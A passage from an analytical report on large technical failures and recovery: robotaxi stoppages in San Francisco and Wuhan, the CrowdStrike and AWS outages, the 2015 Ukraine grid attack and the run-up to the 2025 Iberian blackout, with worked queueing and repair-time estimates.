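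Assuming all 70 assistants are available and each request takes half a minute, they can answer 140 requests a minute. Queues that form below that rate will clear, but if requests arrive faster, the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. At 150 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait more than two minutes.

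The limit drops quickly if fewer people are available or each request takes longer, as this table of requests answered per minute shows.

| Assistants available | 10 seconds per request | 30 seconds per request | 2 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 420 | 140 | 35 |
| 35 | 210 | 70 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 60 | 20 | 5 |

Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per request could handle 140 requests a minute, which is a lot compared with the traffic Waymo reported. If its cars made all 7,000 crossings between noon and the suspension of service, they averaged about 20 a minute. Even if every crossing had produced a request, the assistants would have been busy only 14% of the time. If all 7,000 crossings had happened in the hour before the suspension, the rate would have been 117 a minute, still below the limit.

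With 70 assistants on duty and each answer taking seconds, a staff shortage alone does not explain the backlog. Perhaps far fewer assistants were free, because the pool also serves other cities and each person may handle only the kinds of request they have trained for. Or each answer may have taken minutes. The surge began at about sunset, and a crowded junction without street lighting is hard to judge on a screen, although Waymo has not made that connection. Cars may also have sent several requests for each crossing.

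Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, suggested another cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He has noticed that companies in the industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant clears the third car in a line while the first is still waiting, the third car still can't move and may need clearance again later. Smith offered this as speculation, but it fits the figures better than a shortage of assistants does.

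In practice the wait can't grow for ever, because a waiting car has little need to send new requests. Suppose 300 cars are working in a blackout, and each drives for five minutes between signals that need confirmation. Only ten assistants are free, and together they can answer 20 requests a minute. The queue grows until each car gets one answer every 15 minutes. The car drives for five of those minutes and stands still for ten, so about 200 of the 300 cars are stationary at any moment.

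Thirty assistants would nearly clear that queue, and so would the original ten if the company took 200 cars off the road. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its service after the surge began. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. PG&E had also estimated that the power would return sooner than it did.

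At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood questioned Waymo's reliance on people in the Philippines during an emergency. Markey makes a similar complaint in his report, and adds that a signal takes 250 milliseconds to reach assistants abroad, compared with 150 for those in the United States. There may be good reasons to want assistants with American driving licences, but a tenth of a second makes no difference to a car that has been waiting for several minutes. Distance even helped that evening, because the assistants were all outside the blackout, while assistants at Waymo's San Francisco depots might have lost power.

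### What is known about Wuhan

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026, reporting for Jiemian News) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer, while the app continued to show the trip as active. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". The doors would open, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

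Nobody reported injuries, although online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars. The count of at least 100 stopped cars comes from Chinese media reports, and Baidu has not confirmed it.

Early the next morning, the traffic police attributed the stoppage to a "suspected system failure". They had not completed an investigation, and the phrase could describe a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them. The recorded message suggests a fault in the connection, but the car may play that message whenever a trip is interrupted.

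Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems had probably broken down. He considered this more likely than a driving software failure because so many cars had stopped together. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a bad software update could also stop many cars at once. Lu's account gives Zhu's explanation some support. Lu's car moved off the main carriageway after its emergency call system responded, so it could apparently still drive once contact was restored or it received an instruction.

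The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in late July, almost four months after the stoppage, that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of it, so claims that a cloud service failed are still guesses.

If Zhu is right, the Wuhan cars all depended on a central system or the link to it, and they stopped when they lost it, even though they could otherwise drive. In San Francisco, the cars and the link seem to have kept working, but the remote assistants fell behind. More assistants could have shortened the wait there, but they would not have helped the Wuhan cars, which could not receive their answers. The Wuhan cars needed to be able to leave the road without any contact.

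American companies say their cars can already do this. Waymo says a car that loses touch with remote assistance can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. The blackout did not clearly test this, because Waymo attributes the stoppages to slow answers rather than lost connections. But by Waymo's description, a car with no connection would have pulled over, while a car with a working connection sat at the junction waiting for a reply. Aurora's rule seems better because it applies whenever an answer fails to arrive, whatever the reason.

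### Clearing the streets

Waymo reports that more than 96% of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco ended when the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most 63 that needed someone to retrieve the car. SFCTA says there were at least 63 retrievals, so the two accounts agree. Some of the retrieved cars had already parked out of the way. After suspending the service, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

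It is less clear who moved the 63 cars. Waymo knows of two that first responders moved, and SFCTA says they moved at least two. But The Voice of San Francisco reports that Carroll said city crews had to move many of the stalled cars. She told the supervisors that her staff were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" and that this could delay their response to people in real danger. Waymo agreed at the hearing that city crews do too much of this work. It has trained more than 25,000 first responders to handle its cars, which helps in an emergency but also makes it easier to keep relying on those responders.

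Recovery would have been far slower if the cars had been unable to drive. If Waymo had 20 crews that each needed half an hour to reach and remove a car, they could collect 63 cars in about an hour and a half, but 829 would take nearly 21 hours, even if the streets were clear.

There is no public account of how the stopped cars in Wuhan were cleared from the road. Apollo Go's customer service said only that operations had resumed. The company offered Lu two free rides and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

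Neither city needed its robotaxis for transport, since people could still take a bus or drive themselves when the service stopped. The harm came mostly from where the cars stopped, and a fleet that had parked at the kerb would have done little damage. Losing the rides would matter more if many residents gave up their own cars and taxi drivers left the trade. Smith says that he and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover mass dependence on automated vehicles, overwhelmed assistants and lost communications. In 2024, a federal advisory committee that has since been disbanded recommended that planners consider how a loss of skills or labour would affect an evacuation.

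### Is stopping the safe choice?

Waymo's cars wait for confirmation to avoid entering a junction when they shouldn't. For a single car, this is hard to fault, because a collision at a dark junction could kill someone, while a pause usually delays other drivers by a minute or two. Gaslamp's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* compares this pause to the fail-safe modes of aircraft and other safety-critical systems, which specify in advance how a system should shut down when something goes wrong.

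Waymo also told Markey in a letter that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. It told the hearing that the reduction in San Francisco was 88%. Waymo publishes its data and methods, and had reached 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025. The comparison is the company's own, but it covers a lot of driving, and a city that banned the cars because of one bad evening might well end up with more injuries.

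The comparison with human drivers counts only crashes, though, so it leaves out what went wrong in the blackout, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay. The case for stopping also gets weaker as more cars stop together, because traffic can usually get round one stationary car, but several at the same junction may block the street. Power grids have the same problem when many power stations disconnect at once to protect themselves.

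It also matters where a car stops. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't finish its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the industry's standard definitions should set a minimum standard for this state, which a car stopped in a live traffic lane would not meet. Those definitions also rank automation by level, and a car needs a person ready to take over at level 3 but not at level 4. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help in a live lane, where no human driver would pause that way. Robotaxi companies would dislike that classification, since their business depends on having no driver.

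Smith's floor seems right, and Wuhan shows why better than San Francisco does. Stopping on a fast elevated road may not be safe even for one car, because a stationary car there endangers its own passengers. In a gridlocked city centre, however, a car cannot always pull over. At a dark signal, the best choice may be to treat the junction as a four-way stop and then go, as the cars in San Francisco did thousands of times that day.

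### What Waymo and the regulators changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had an alert that warns staff when requests from its cars about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. SFCTA says Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and now sorts operational problems by priority.

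Marking a region as blacked out reduces the assistants' work when they are busiest, so it addresses the cause better than hiring more of them would. It also removes a human check at junctions where the software used to request confirmation. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage without it, but Waymo has not published a comparison of crossings with and without confirmation. The marking also creates a small dependency that all the cars share. If nobody marks the region, or the message doesn't reach the cars, they will presumably start requesting confirmation again.

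Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. It also opposed a fixed limit on how long passengers may wait for customer support, arguing that staffing changes as a fleet grows and the software improves. At the March hearing it apologised for its poor communication with the city but declined to say when it could respond faster.

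San Francisco can't impose its own conditions, because the state regulates robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles licenses the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger services. The commission's reporting rules define the two-minute stop, and without them there might be no public count. Waymo at first claimed the count was confidential, but released it three weeks later.

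A state law, AB 1777, covers how robotaxi companies deal with emergency crews and lets crews tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. Mahmood told the hearing that the law requires an answer within 30 seconds, and a 53-minute hold is more than 100 times as long. A faster hotline would help a fire engine get past a stuck car, but it would not speed up the remote assistance the car is waiting for. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked the national road safety regulator to investigate.

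China reacted more strongly. In April, the authorities stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to another city. Baidu's service in Wuhan was suspended during the investigation, but existing services elsewhere continued. Three government agencies met officials from the cities involved and told local governments to review their arrangements. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports*.

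The freeze lasted about three months. By late July, Bloomberg's sources said regulators had finished an industry-wide review in June and some cities were gradually issuing permits again. One of the first went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars since early July, some with a safety driver on board. The central government was drafting new rules for highly automated driving.

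China's regulators halted the growth of a whole industry, while California let Waymo resume the next day. But the public knows much more about the San Francisco stoppage, because there is a timeline, a count of stops and a recorded hearing. Other cities planning for robotaxis can learn from those records, but not much from the Wuhan stoppage, because its cause hasn't been published.

SFist's *As Waymo works to solve problems, it creates new ones* (2026) reported in June that Waymo had since suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area and three other places while it reconsidered how its cars handle roadworks. A rider had said that one of the cars drove through an active work zone.

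On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco and at least two Waymo cars got stuck, one blocking a junction. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents based on press reports, says that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused the service at around 11 a.m. This looks like a better response than the one the previous December, although floods don't test the change to how the cars handle traffic lights that are out.

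Waymo also had a weather forecast, but an earthquake would give it no time to take some of its cars off the road, and could cut off traffic signals, mobile networks and depots at the same time. After the blackout, the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

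## Worldwide computing failures and their repair: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Amazon Web Services in 2025

A fault in widely used software can stop machines on every continent within the same hour, whereas an earthquake would strand robotaxis in one region, and crews from elsewhere could help. On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted most of the services in its busiest region, Northern Virginia. AI caused neither failure. Engineers corrected the original fault in under three hours both times, but full recovery took more than a day for AWS and well over a week for the computers that CrowdStrike's update had crashed.

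### A list with one value missing

CrowdStrike's Falcon watches computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor, the software installed on each machine, runs partly in the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies want to run software there because it can observe the whole machine, start before malicious programs do, and resist attempts to disable it. But while a user can reopen a web browser after it crashes, a serious error in the kernel stops Windows itself.

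CrowdStrike updated its Falcon sensor in two ways. New versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small settings files, which describe newly discovered methods of attack, went out without these stages. The files are separate from the AI models that Falcon also contains.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule that could set conditions on 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months. A wildcard in a field matches any value, so the sensor does not need to look the value up. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, as did the first rules that customers received. The program that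 checked new rules before release was also written as if the sensor would supply 21 values.

One of two new rules released on 19 July required the sensor to check the 21st field. The sensor had been given only 20 values, so it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike distributed the file for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. That is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were offline during those 78 minutes. It was just after midnight in New York and early afternoon in Sydney, so many American office computers were presumably unaffected because they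 had been switched off for the night.

### Repairing one computer

From 05:27, working machines could download a corrected file through the same CrowdStrike update channel that had delivered the faulty one. A crashed machine had to start Windows and stay connected long enough to download the file, but Windows often crashed again first.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) tells technicians to start by restarting the computer, preferably with a network cable plugged in. A cable connects much faster than Wi-Fi, so the corrected file may arrive before the next crash. If it doesn't, the technician starts Windows in safe mode, which loads only essential software. The technician then deletes the faulty file from the sensor's folder and restarts the computer. If the disk is encrypted, the technician may first need a recovery key. If the company keeps its recovery keys on a server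 that has also crashed, it has to repair that server first.

Each repair was simple, but at 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million computers would take over two million hours, or roughly a thousand working years. Customers could do it within days because they had so many people on hand. CrowdStrike published a video showing remote workers how to repair their own laptops.

Servers in the cloud were easier to reach. A technician could remotely detach a crashed server's virtual disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the faulty file and put the disk back. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. It also added the file to its list of known threats, which allowed some crashing machines with a strong network connection to recover without a technician.

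By the afternoon of 24 July, California time, nearly six days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been before the update. The figure reached about 99% on 29 July, within the normal weekly variation. These percentages overstate how complete the repair was because they include machines that never crashed. If half of all Windows machines running Falcon had crashed, 97% online would mean that about 6% of the crashed machines were still down.

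### Why Delta took five days

The same file reached American, United and Delta on the same night, but they recovered at different speeds. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* reports that American had largely recovered by that evening and cancelled only 51 of its mainline flights the next day. United took three days to recover and cancelled more than 1,400 flights. Delta took five days and cancelled about 7,000. Southwest and Alaska, which did not use CrowdStrike, cancelled fewer than six flights each, according to CBS News' *Airlines, government and businesses rush to get back on track*.

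Some of the delay came from repairing machines. United's technicians fixed more than 26,000 computers and other devices one at a time across 365 airports, CIO Dive reports. Delta says it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and that 60% of its most important applications, including the backup systems, relied on Windows. Backups that run on the same software as the main systems can't replace them when that software fails.

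Delta's flights remained disrupted after its computers were repaired because the airline had lost track of its crews. *Southwest’s crisis 2 years ago should have been a warning to Delta* (Webster, 2024) quotes Delta's chief information officer telling employees that everything except the crew-scheduling system was running. Kathleen Bangs, a spokesperson for the flight-tracking website FlightAware, had heard from pilots who were in position and ready to fly but couldn't get into the system or weren't recognised by it. Delta says the system had received a large amount of incomplete data because of the disruption. Each cancellation left more crews and aircraft in the wrong place, so planners had to reconstruct what had already happened while the next day's schedule was breaking down.

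Southwest suffered a similar collapse in December 2022, when storms disrupted its crew schedules and it cancelled nearly 17,000 flights. This suggests that an airline's crew scheduling can be fragile whatever the cause of the initial disruption.

Delta also had few spare seats for rebooking passengers, because its planes were more than 90% full on its busiest weekend of the summer. If every plane is the same size and exactly 90% full, the passengers from one cancelled flight need all the empty seats on nine others.

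Delta's own share of the blame is disputed. A lawyer for Microsoft wrote that Delta had apparently not modernised its computing, while Delta blames CrowdStrike and is suing it for more than $500 million. American has explained its quick recovery only in general terms. Its chief executive credited early action to keep track of aircraft and crews, which fits what went wrong at Delta. Daniel Stecher of IBS Software, which sells systems to airlines, said chance may also have played a part, for example in whether an experienced person was on shift that night.

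In Portland, Oregon, the update affected 266 of the city's 487 computer systems. Emergency calls still came through, and dispatchers tracked them with pen and paper for a few hours. This fallback worked, though tracking the crews for thousands of flights on paper would be much harder.

### Releasing an update in stages

CrowdStrike could have prevented most of the damage by sending the file to a small group first. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company found and withdrew the file within 78 minutes, so the second group would not have received it. CrowdStrike now releases these files to successively larger groups, waiting between releases, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

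Staged release makes the last group wait longer for protection against a new kind of attack. It also works only for faults that appear while engineers are watching the first group. The sensor version that supplied 20 values instead of 21 went through a staged release in February but caused no trouble until July, because no rule had used the missing value. A shared AI model that errs only during a rare event, such as a once-in-a-decade frost, could likewise pass every stage.

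Microsoft has since added another way for repairs to reach a computer. *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows*, from Microsoft, explains that after several failed starts, the PC opens a separate recovery environment, connects to the internet and looks for a fix from Microsoft, which it can install before restarting. This would probably have helped in 2024, since the recovery environment doesn't depend on Windows starting normally. But Directions on Microsoft (2025) warns that Microsoft must first supply the fix, and that somebody will probably still have to deal with individual PCs because of encryption keys. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (2026) reports that users and administrators can also return a PC to an earlier state after a bad update.

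### How a cloud database lost its address

The AWS failure began in DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines that can respond. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records. AWS has to update them often as it adds machines or machines fail, so it automated the work.

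One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate groups of data centres and apply the plans to the directory. If one copy fails, the others continue. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two of them combined to erase an address:

1. The first Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began updating the records. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
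2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans. The second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to all the records and began deleting plans that were far out of date.
3. The first Enactor reached the record for DynamoDB's main address in the region and replaced the new plan with its own old one. Its earlier check was now out of date, and it didn't check again.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan because of its age. That plan was now in force, so the deletion removed every numerical address from the record.

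Programs could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB through that address. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any Enactor from applying later plans, so a person had to intervene.

The AWS failure is closer to Perrow's idea of a normal accident than the CrowdStrike crash is. Both Enactors followed their rules, and the damage came from an unlikely overlap in their timing. Having several Enactors also made the fault possible, since a single one working through one plan at a time could not have overwritten another's work. But if AWS had only one, the updates would stop whenever it broke down.

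### Why recovery outlasted the first repair

The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced the problem to the directory by 12:38 a.m. The failure had also broken internal tools they needed, and they got some of these working by 1:15 with temporary measures. They had restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours and 37 minutes after the address disappeared. AWS's services did not broadly return to normal until 2:20 that afternoon, almost 12 hours later.

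Much of the delay involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management program holds a temporary "lease" on each physical machine, which it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. New virtual servers can start only on machines with a current lease. The checks rely on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept working normally, but customers could not start new ones.

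When the database recovered, the management program tried to renew the leases on a huge number of machines at once. This took so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

This can stop all progress. Suppose the program can process 100 requests a minute, each request expires after five minutes, and 10,000 arrive at once. The first 500 succeed. The other 9,500 expire, and new requests replace them at the back of the queue. If the program still spends time on each expired request, it needs another 95 minutes to reach the new ones, which will have expired too, so it works at full speed without renewing any more leases. If engineers empty the queue and let in only 100 requests a minute, the program can renew the remaining 9,500 leases in 95 minutes.

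AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation, so its engineers cautiously tried several measures. At 4:14 a.m., almost two hours after the database had recovered, they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the management program. This cleared the queues, and by 5:28 every lease had been restored. The engineers evidently understood the system well enough to improvise a repair, though a rehearsed one might have been quicker. AWS is now building tests of this recovery process.

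The system that sends network settings to new virtual servers then developed a backlog too, so some servers started but could not communicate. AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers, run automatic health checks. Working machines failed these checks and were taken out of service, then put back when the next check succeeded. The constant changes overloaded the checking system, which triggered further automatic removals. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic removals, and all the healthy capacity returned. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once, which resembles the limit on large moves that RAND's researchers favoured for power grids.

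Dependencies between services also slowed the repair. Some of the tools engineers needed to restore DynamoDB did not work until the temporary measures had reconnected internal services to it. Grid engineers have a similar problem in a black start. Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, depended on EC2 in a less obvious way. When some of its machines could not renew their credentials, its automation tried to replace those machines with new virtual servers, which EC2 could not supply. AWS restored the last of the affected Redshift clusters at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the failure began.

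### Effects beyond Northern Virginia

AWS divides its cloud into regions partly so that a failure in one leaves the others working. This failure mostly stayed in Northern Virginia, but some customers elsewhere could not sign in to AWS's management website. Some Redshift users in every region also lost access for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift look up user groups in Northern Virginia.

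AWS's customer support site switched to another region, as designed, but still locked out legitimate users. AWS had built the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. The system returned invalid responses instead, so the site did not bypass it.

Some callers to call centres that run on Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The AWS summary does not cover Amazon's warehouses or whether the robots there kept moving.

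### The case for repairing everything from one place

The cloud's defenders can point out that AWS recovered much sooner than CrowdStrike's customers did.

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | AWS, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct the original fault | 78 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Time to broad recovery | Nearly 6 days (97% of sensors online) | 14½ hours (most services normal) |
| Last reported recovery | Nearly 11 days (99% of sensors online) | 28 hours (last Redshift clusters) |
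| Who made the repairs | Largely customers' technicians, often one machine at a time | AWS's engineers, from a distance |

The recovery rows don't measure exactly the same thing, and many of CrowdStrike's customers had machines working again within hours. The difference is still large, and it is evidence in favor of central operation. AWS's engineers could repair the service for all its customers without visiting any of them. A small company that ran its own database might have had nobody who could diagnose such a fault at midnight.

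However, CrowdStrike also had a central team of experts, and it corrected the fault faster than AWS did. Microsoft (2024) says it added more than 5,000 support engineers. These experts could not reach the crashed machines through the usual channel, so customers had to do much of the work. Central repair is fast when the experts can still reach the broken systems. If the robotaxis in Wuhan stopped because they lost contact with Baidu, a similar team there would have had the same difficulty reaching them.

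Central operation may also make failures rarer, because a large provider can afford better engineers and more spare equipment. AWS keeps a public list of its major failures, and its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier one in which the same database also affected services that depended on it. But these reports can't establish that failures are rarer, because a fair comparison would need similar records from companies that run their own servers, and most have no reason to publish them.

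Even if failures become rarer, they may do more harm when they happen. Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own records system, and each system is down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times. On average, fewer than one hospital is without records at any moment, and its neighbours can take urgent patients. Now suppose they all move to one cloud service that is down for only five hours a year. Each hospital has a quarter of its former downtime, but all 100 lose their records together. Whoever plans emergency care for the region would have good reason to object to the move, even though it would be the right choice for a manager who looks only at her own hospital.

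Customers can limit this risk without leaving the cloud. During the AWS failure, those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although changes were slow to pass to and from Northern Virginia. InfoQ (2025) reports that the failure set off debate about using several regions or leaving public clouds. A second region costs money, and the sign-in failures suggest that customers should test whether it works without the first.

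### If the machines were robots

Many of the computers that crashed in 2024 had a person sitting in front of them who could restart them and follow instructions. United's 26,000 machines averaged about 71 per airport, and staff could presumably walk up to most of them. Robots often work where nobody is standing by. A robot may have no screen or keyboard, and it may have stopped in the middle of a dense block of shelves or with a heavy load in the air. A technician has to make it safe before repairing its software. After the repair, the robot has to establish where it is and what it is carrying, much as Delta had to find its crews after its computers were running again.

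Travel adds to repair time. If 3,000 robots are in one place and each needs 15 minutes of work, 50 technicians can repair them in 15 hours. If the robots are scattered across a country and each takes another 45 minutes to reach, the same technicians need 60 hours of nonstop work.

Designers can avoid many of these visits. A robot could keep a copy of its last working software and go back to it automatically after several failed starts, without needing a network. It could also carry a second, simpler computer with its own connection, which engineers could use to repair the main one, much as technicians repaired the disks of crashed cloud servers. The second computer would have to receive its updates separately, or a single bad update could disable both.

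Technicians would still have to visit some robots, for instance those that had run out of battery or dropped their load. If the technicians' vans were driverless and had loaded the same update, the technicians would be stuck at the depot, much like Forster's committee when the Mending Apparatus itself needed repair.

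## How the power came back: Ukraine in 2015 and Spain and Portugal in 2025

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The high-voltage grid stayed live, and crews drove to the substations and reconnected customers by hand within hours, without their usual computers. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity in less than half a minute. AI caused neither blackout. Unlike the Ukrainian companies, the Spanish and Portuguese operators had to restart the grid itself. According to the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026), restoring it took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

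### Three companies in half an hour

The attack on Ukraine began with emails to office staff. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, describes Word and Excel attachments that installed malicious software when the reader clicked to enable a feature. The attackers stole passwords, used them to enter the control networks through the companies' remote-access connections, and probably spent six months or more studying what they found. The first emails may date from May 2014, according to *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), by CyOTE, a US programme on the security of industrial equipment.

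The attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes. They used the dispatchers' everyday control software to open breakers at more than 50 substations. At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, 30 substations went offline starting at about 3:35 p.m.

Much of the rest of the attack delayed the repair. The attackers wiped computers and used the companies' backup power supplies to cause further disruption. They made thousands of calls to one company's call centre so that customers could not report outages. They also overwrote the software inside the converters that carry commands from the control network to substation equipment, which ruined them for good. Even with the attackers locked out, dispatchers could not have operated those substations from their desks.

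The companies switched to manual operation. This generally means that someone at the substation confirms with the dispatcher that a line is safe to energise, then closes the breaker with a local control. Kyivoblenergo's substations were off for three hours. E-ISAC and SANS cite a Ukrainian news headline that reports a six-hour outage at another of the companies, whose region lost half its supply.

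Such a recovery takes enough people as well as the right skill. If a crew needs 45 minutes to reach and restore each substation, it can restore four in three hours, so restoring 30 in that time would take eight crews. Two crews would need more than 11 hours.

Repairing the automation took far longer than restoring power. On 25 February 2016, 64 days after the attack, the US Department of Homeland Security reported that the companies were still running their networks in a constrained way, so the fallback had to work for months, through a Ukrainian winter.

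E-ISAC and SANS rate the attack as minor on a national scale, since it affected a small share of Ukraine's customers for a few hours. It hit only the distribution networks, so power was still available on the other side of the open breakers. If the crews had not known how to close the breakers by hand, customers might have waited days for engineers to replace equipment and rebuild computers. But most of the country's distribution companies were unaffected and could have lent crews. Borrowed crews could not have restored power by hand for a company whose substations had no manual controls.

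### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Some American politicians concluded that Ukraine had been saved by equipment that people could still work by hand, and that their own more automated grid might do worse. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch proposed the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in December 2019 as part of its annual defence legislation. The act set up a two-year pilot programme in which the national laboratories would work with volunteer energy companies to find weaknesses in control systems and study ways to isolate the most important systems, including analogue devices and physical controls that an intruder cannot reach through a network.

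The act also called for a national engineering strategy, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022. It encourages the sensible practice of designing equipment so that someone who takes over the computers still can't cause a disaster. For example, a mechanical valve can release excess pressure regardless of what the software does. But the act funded research and did not require utilities to keep manual switches. The strategy also doesn't establish how many hours an American utility would need to restore 50 substations by hand.

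The comparison behind the act is plausible, though the Ukrainian companies were not as old-fashioned as it implies. E-ISAC and SANS think they were attractive targets because their networks were automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely. The companies recovered because they had kept manual operation when they adopted remote control. An American utility might do as well if its crews still switch by hand during maintenance, but probably not if it has cut those crews.

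### Why voltage rises on a mild spring day

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place. Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400 kilovolts, and the operator has to keep them between 380 and 435. If the voltage at a power station rises too far, the station disconnects to protect its equipment.

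Operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, which is energy that moves back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. The current reverses direction 100 times a second, and coils and cables store a little energy in one part of each cycle and return it in the next. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Spain's voltages therefore tend to be high in spring, when demand is low and the lines carry little power, according to the Spanish government's report on the blackout.

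Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, can bring the voltage down with *reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff switch each one fully on or off. The operator can also pay gas, coal and nuclear stations to run, because those stations have to absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. Wind and solar farms absorbed it only in a fixed proportion to their output. At the limit the rules allowed, a farm producing 100 megawatts would absorb about 20 megavars of reactive power. If it cut its output to 50 megawatts, it would absorb only about ten, even though the lines would then be carrying less power, which raises the voltage.

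Most of these farms could have done more to control the voltage. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, points out that Spain had for many years required them to have voltage control equipment but had not made use of it. The Spanish government says the rules neither required nor allowed the farms to respond to changes in voltage.

### Two hours of warning

Voltages began to swing noticeably at about 10:30 a.m. on 28 April. Electricity prices had just turned negative, so solar farms could earn money by producing less, and many apparently did. Their output fell while the sun was still climbing, and the voltage rose.

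Soon after noon, power twice began to surge back and forth between the peninsula and the rest of Europe. Dispatchers followed a protocol they had agreed with France, cutting exports and setting a direct-current link to send France a constant 1,000 megawatts. The surges died away by 12:21, but with exports reduced, the lines carried less power, which pushed the voltage up.

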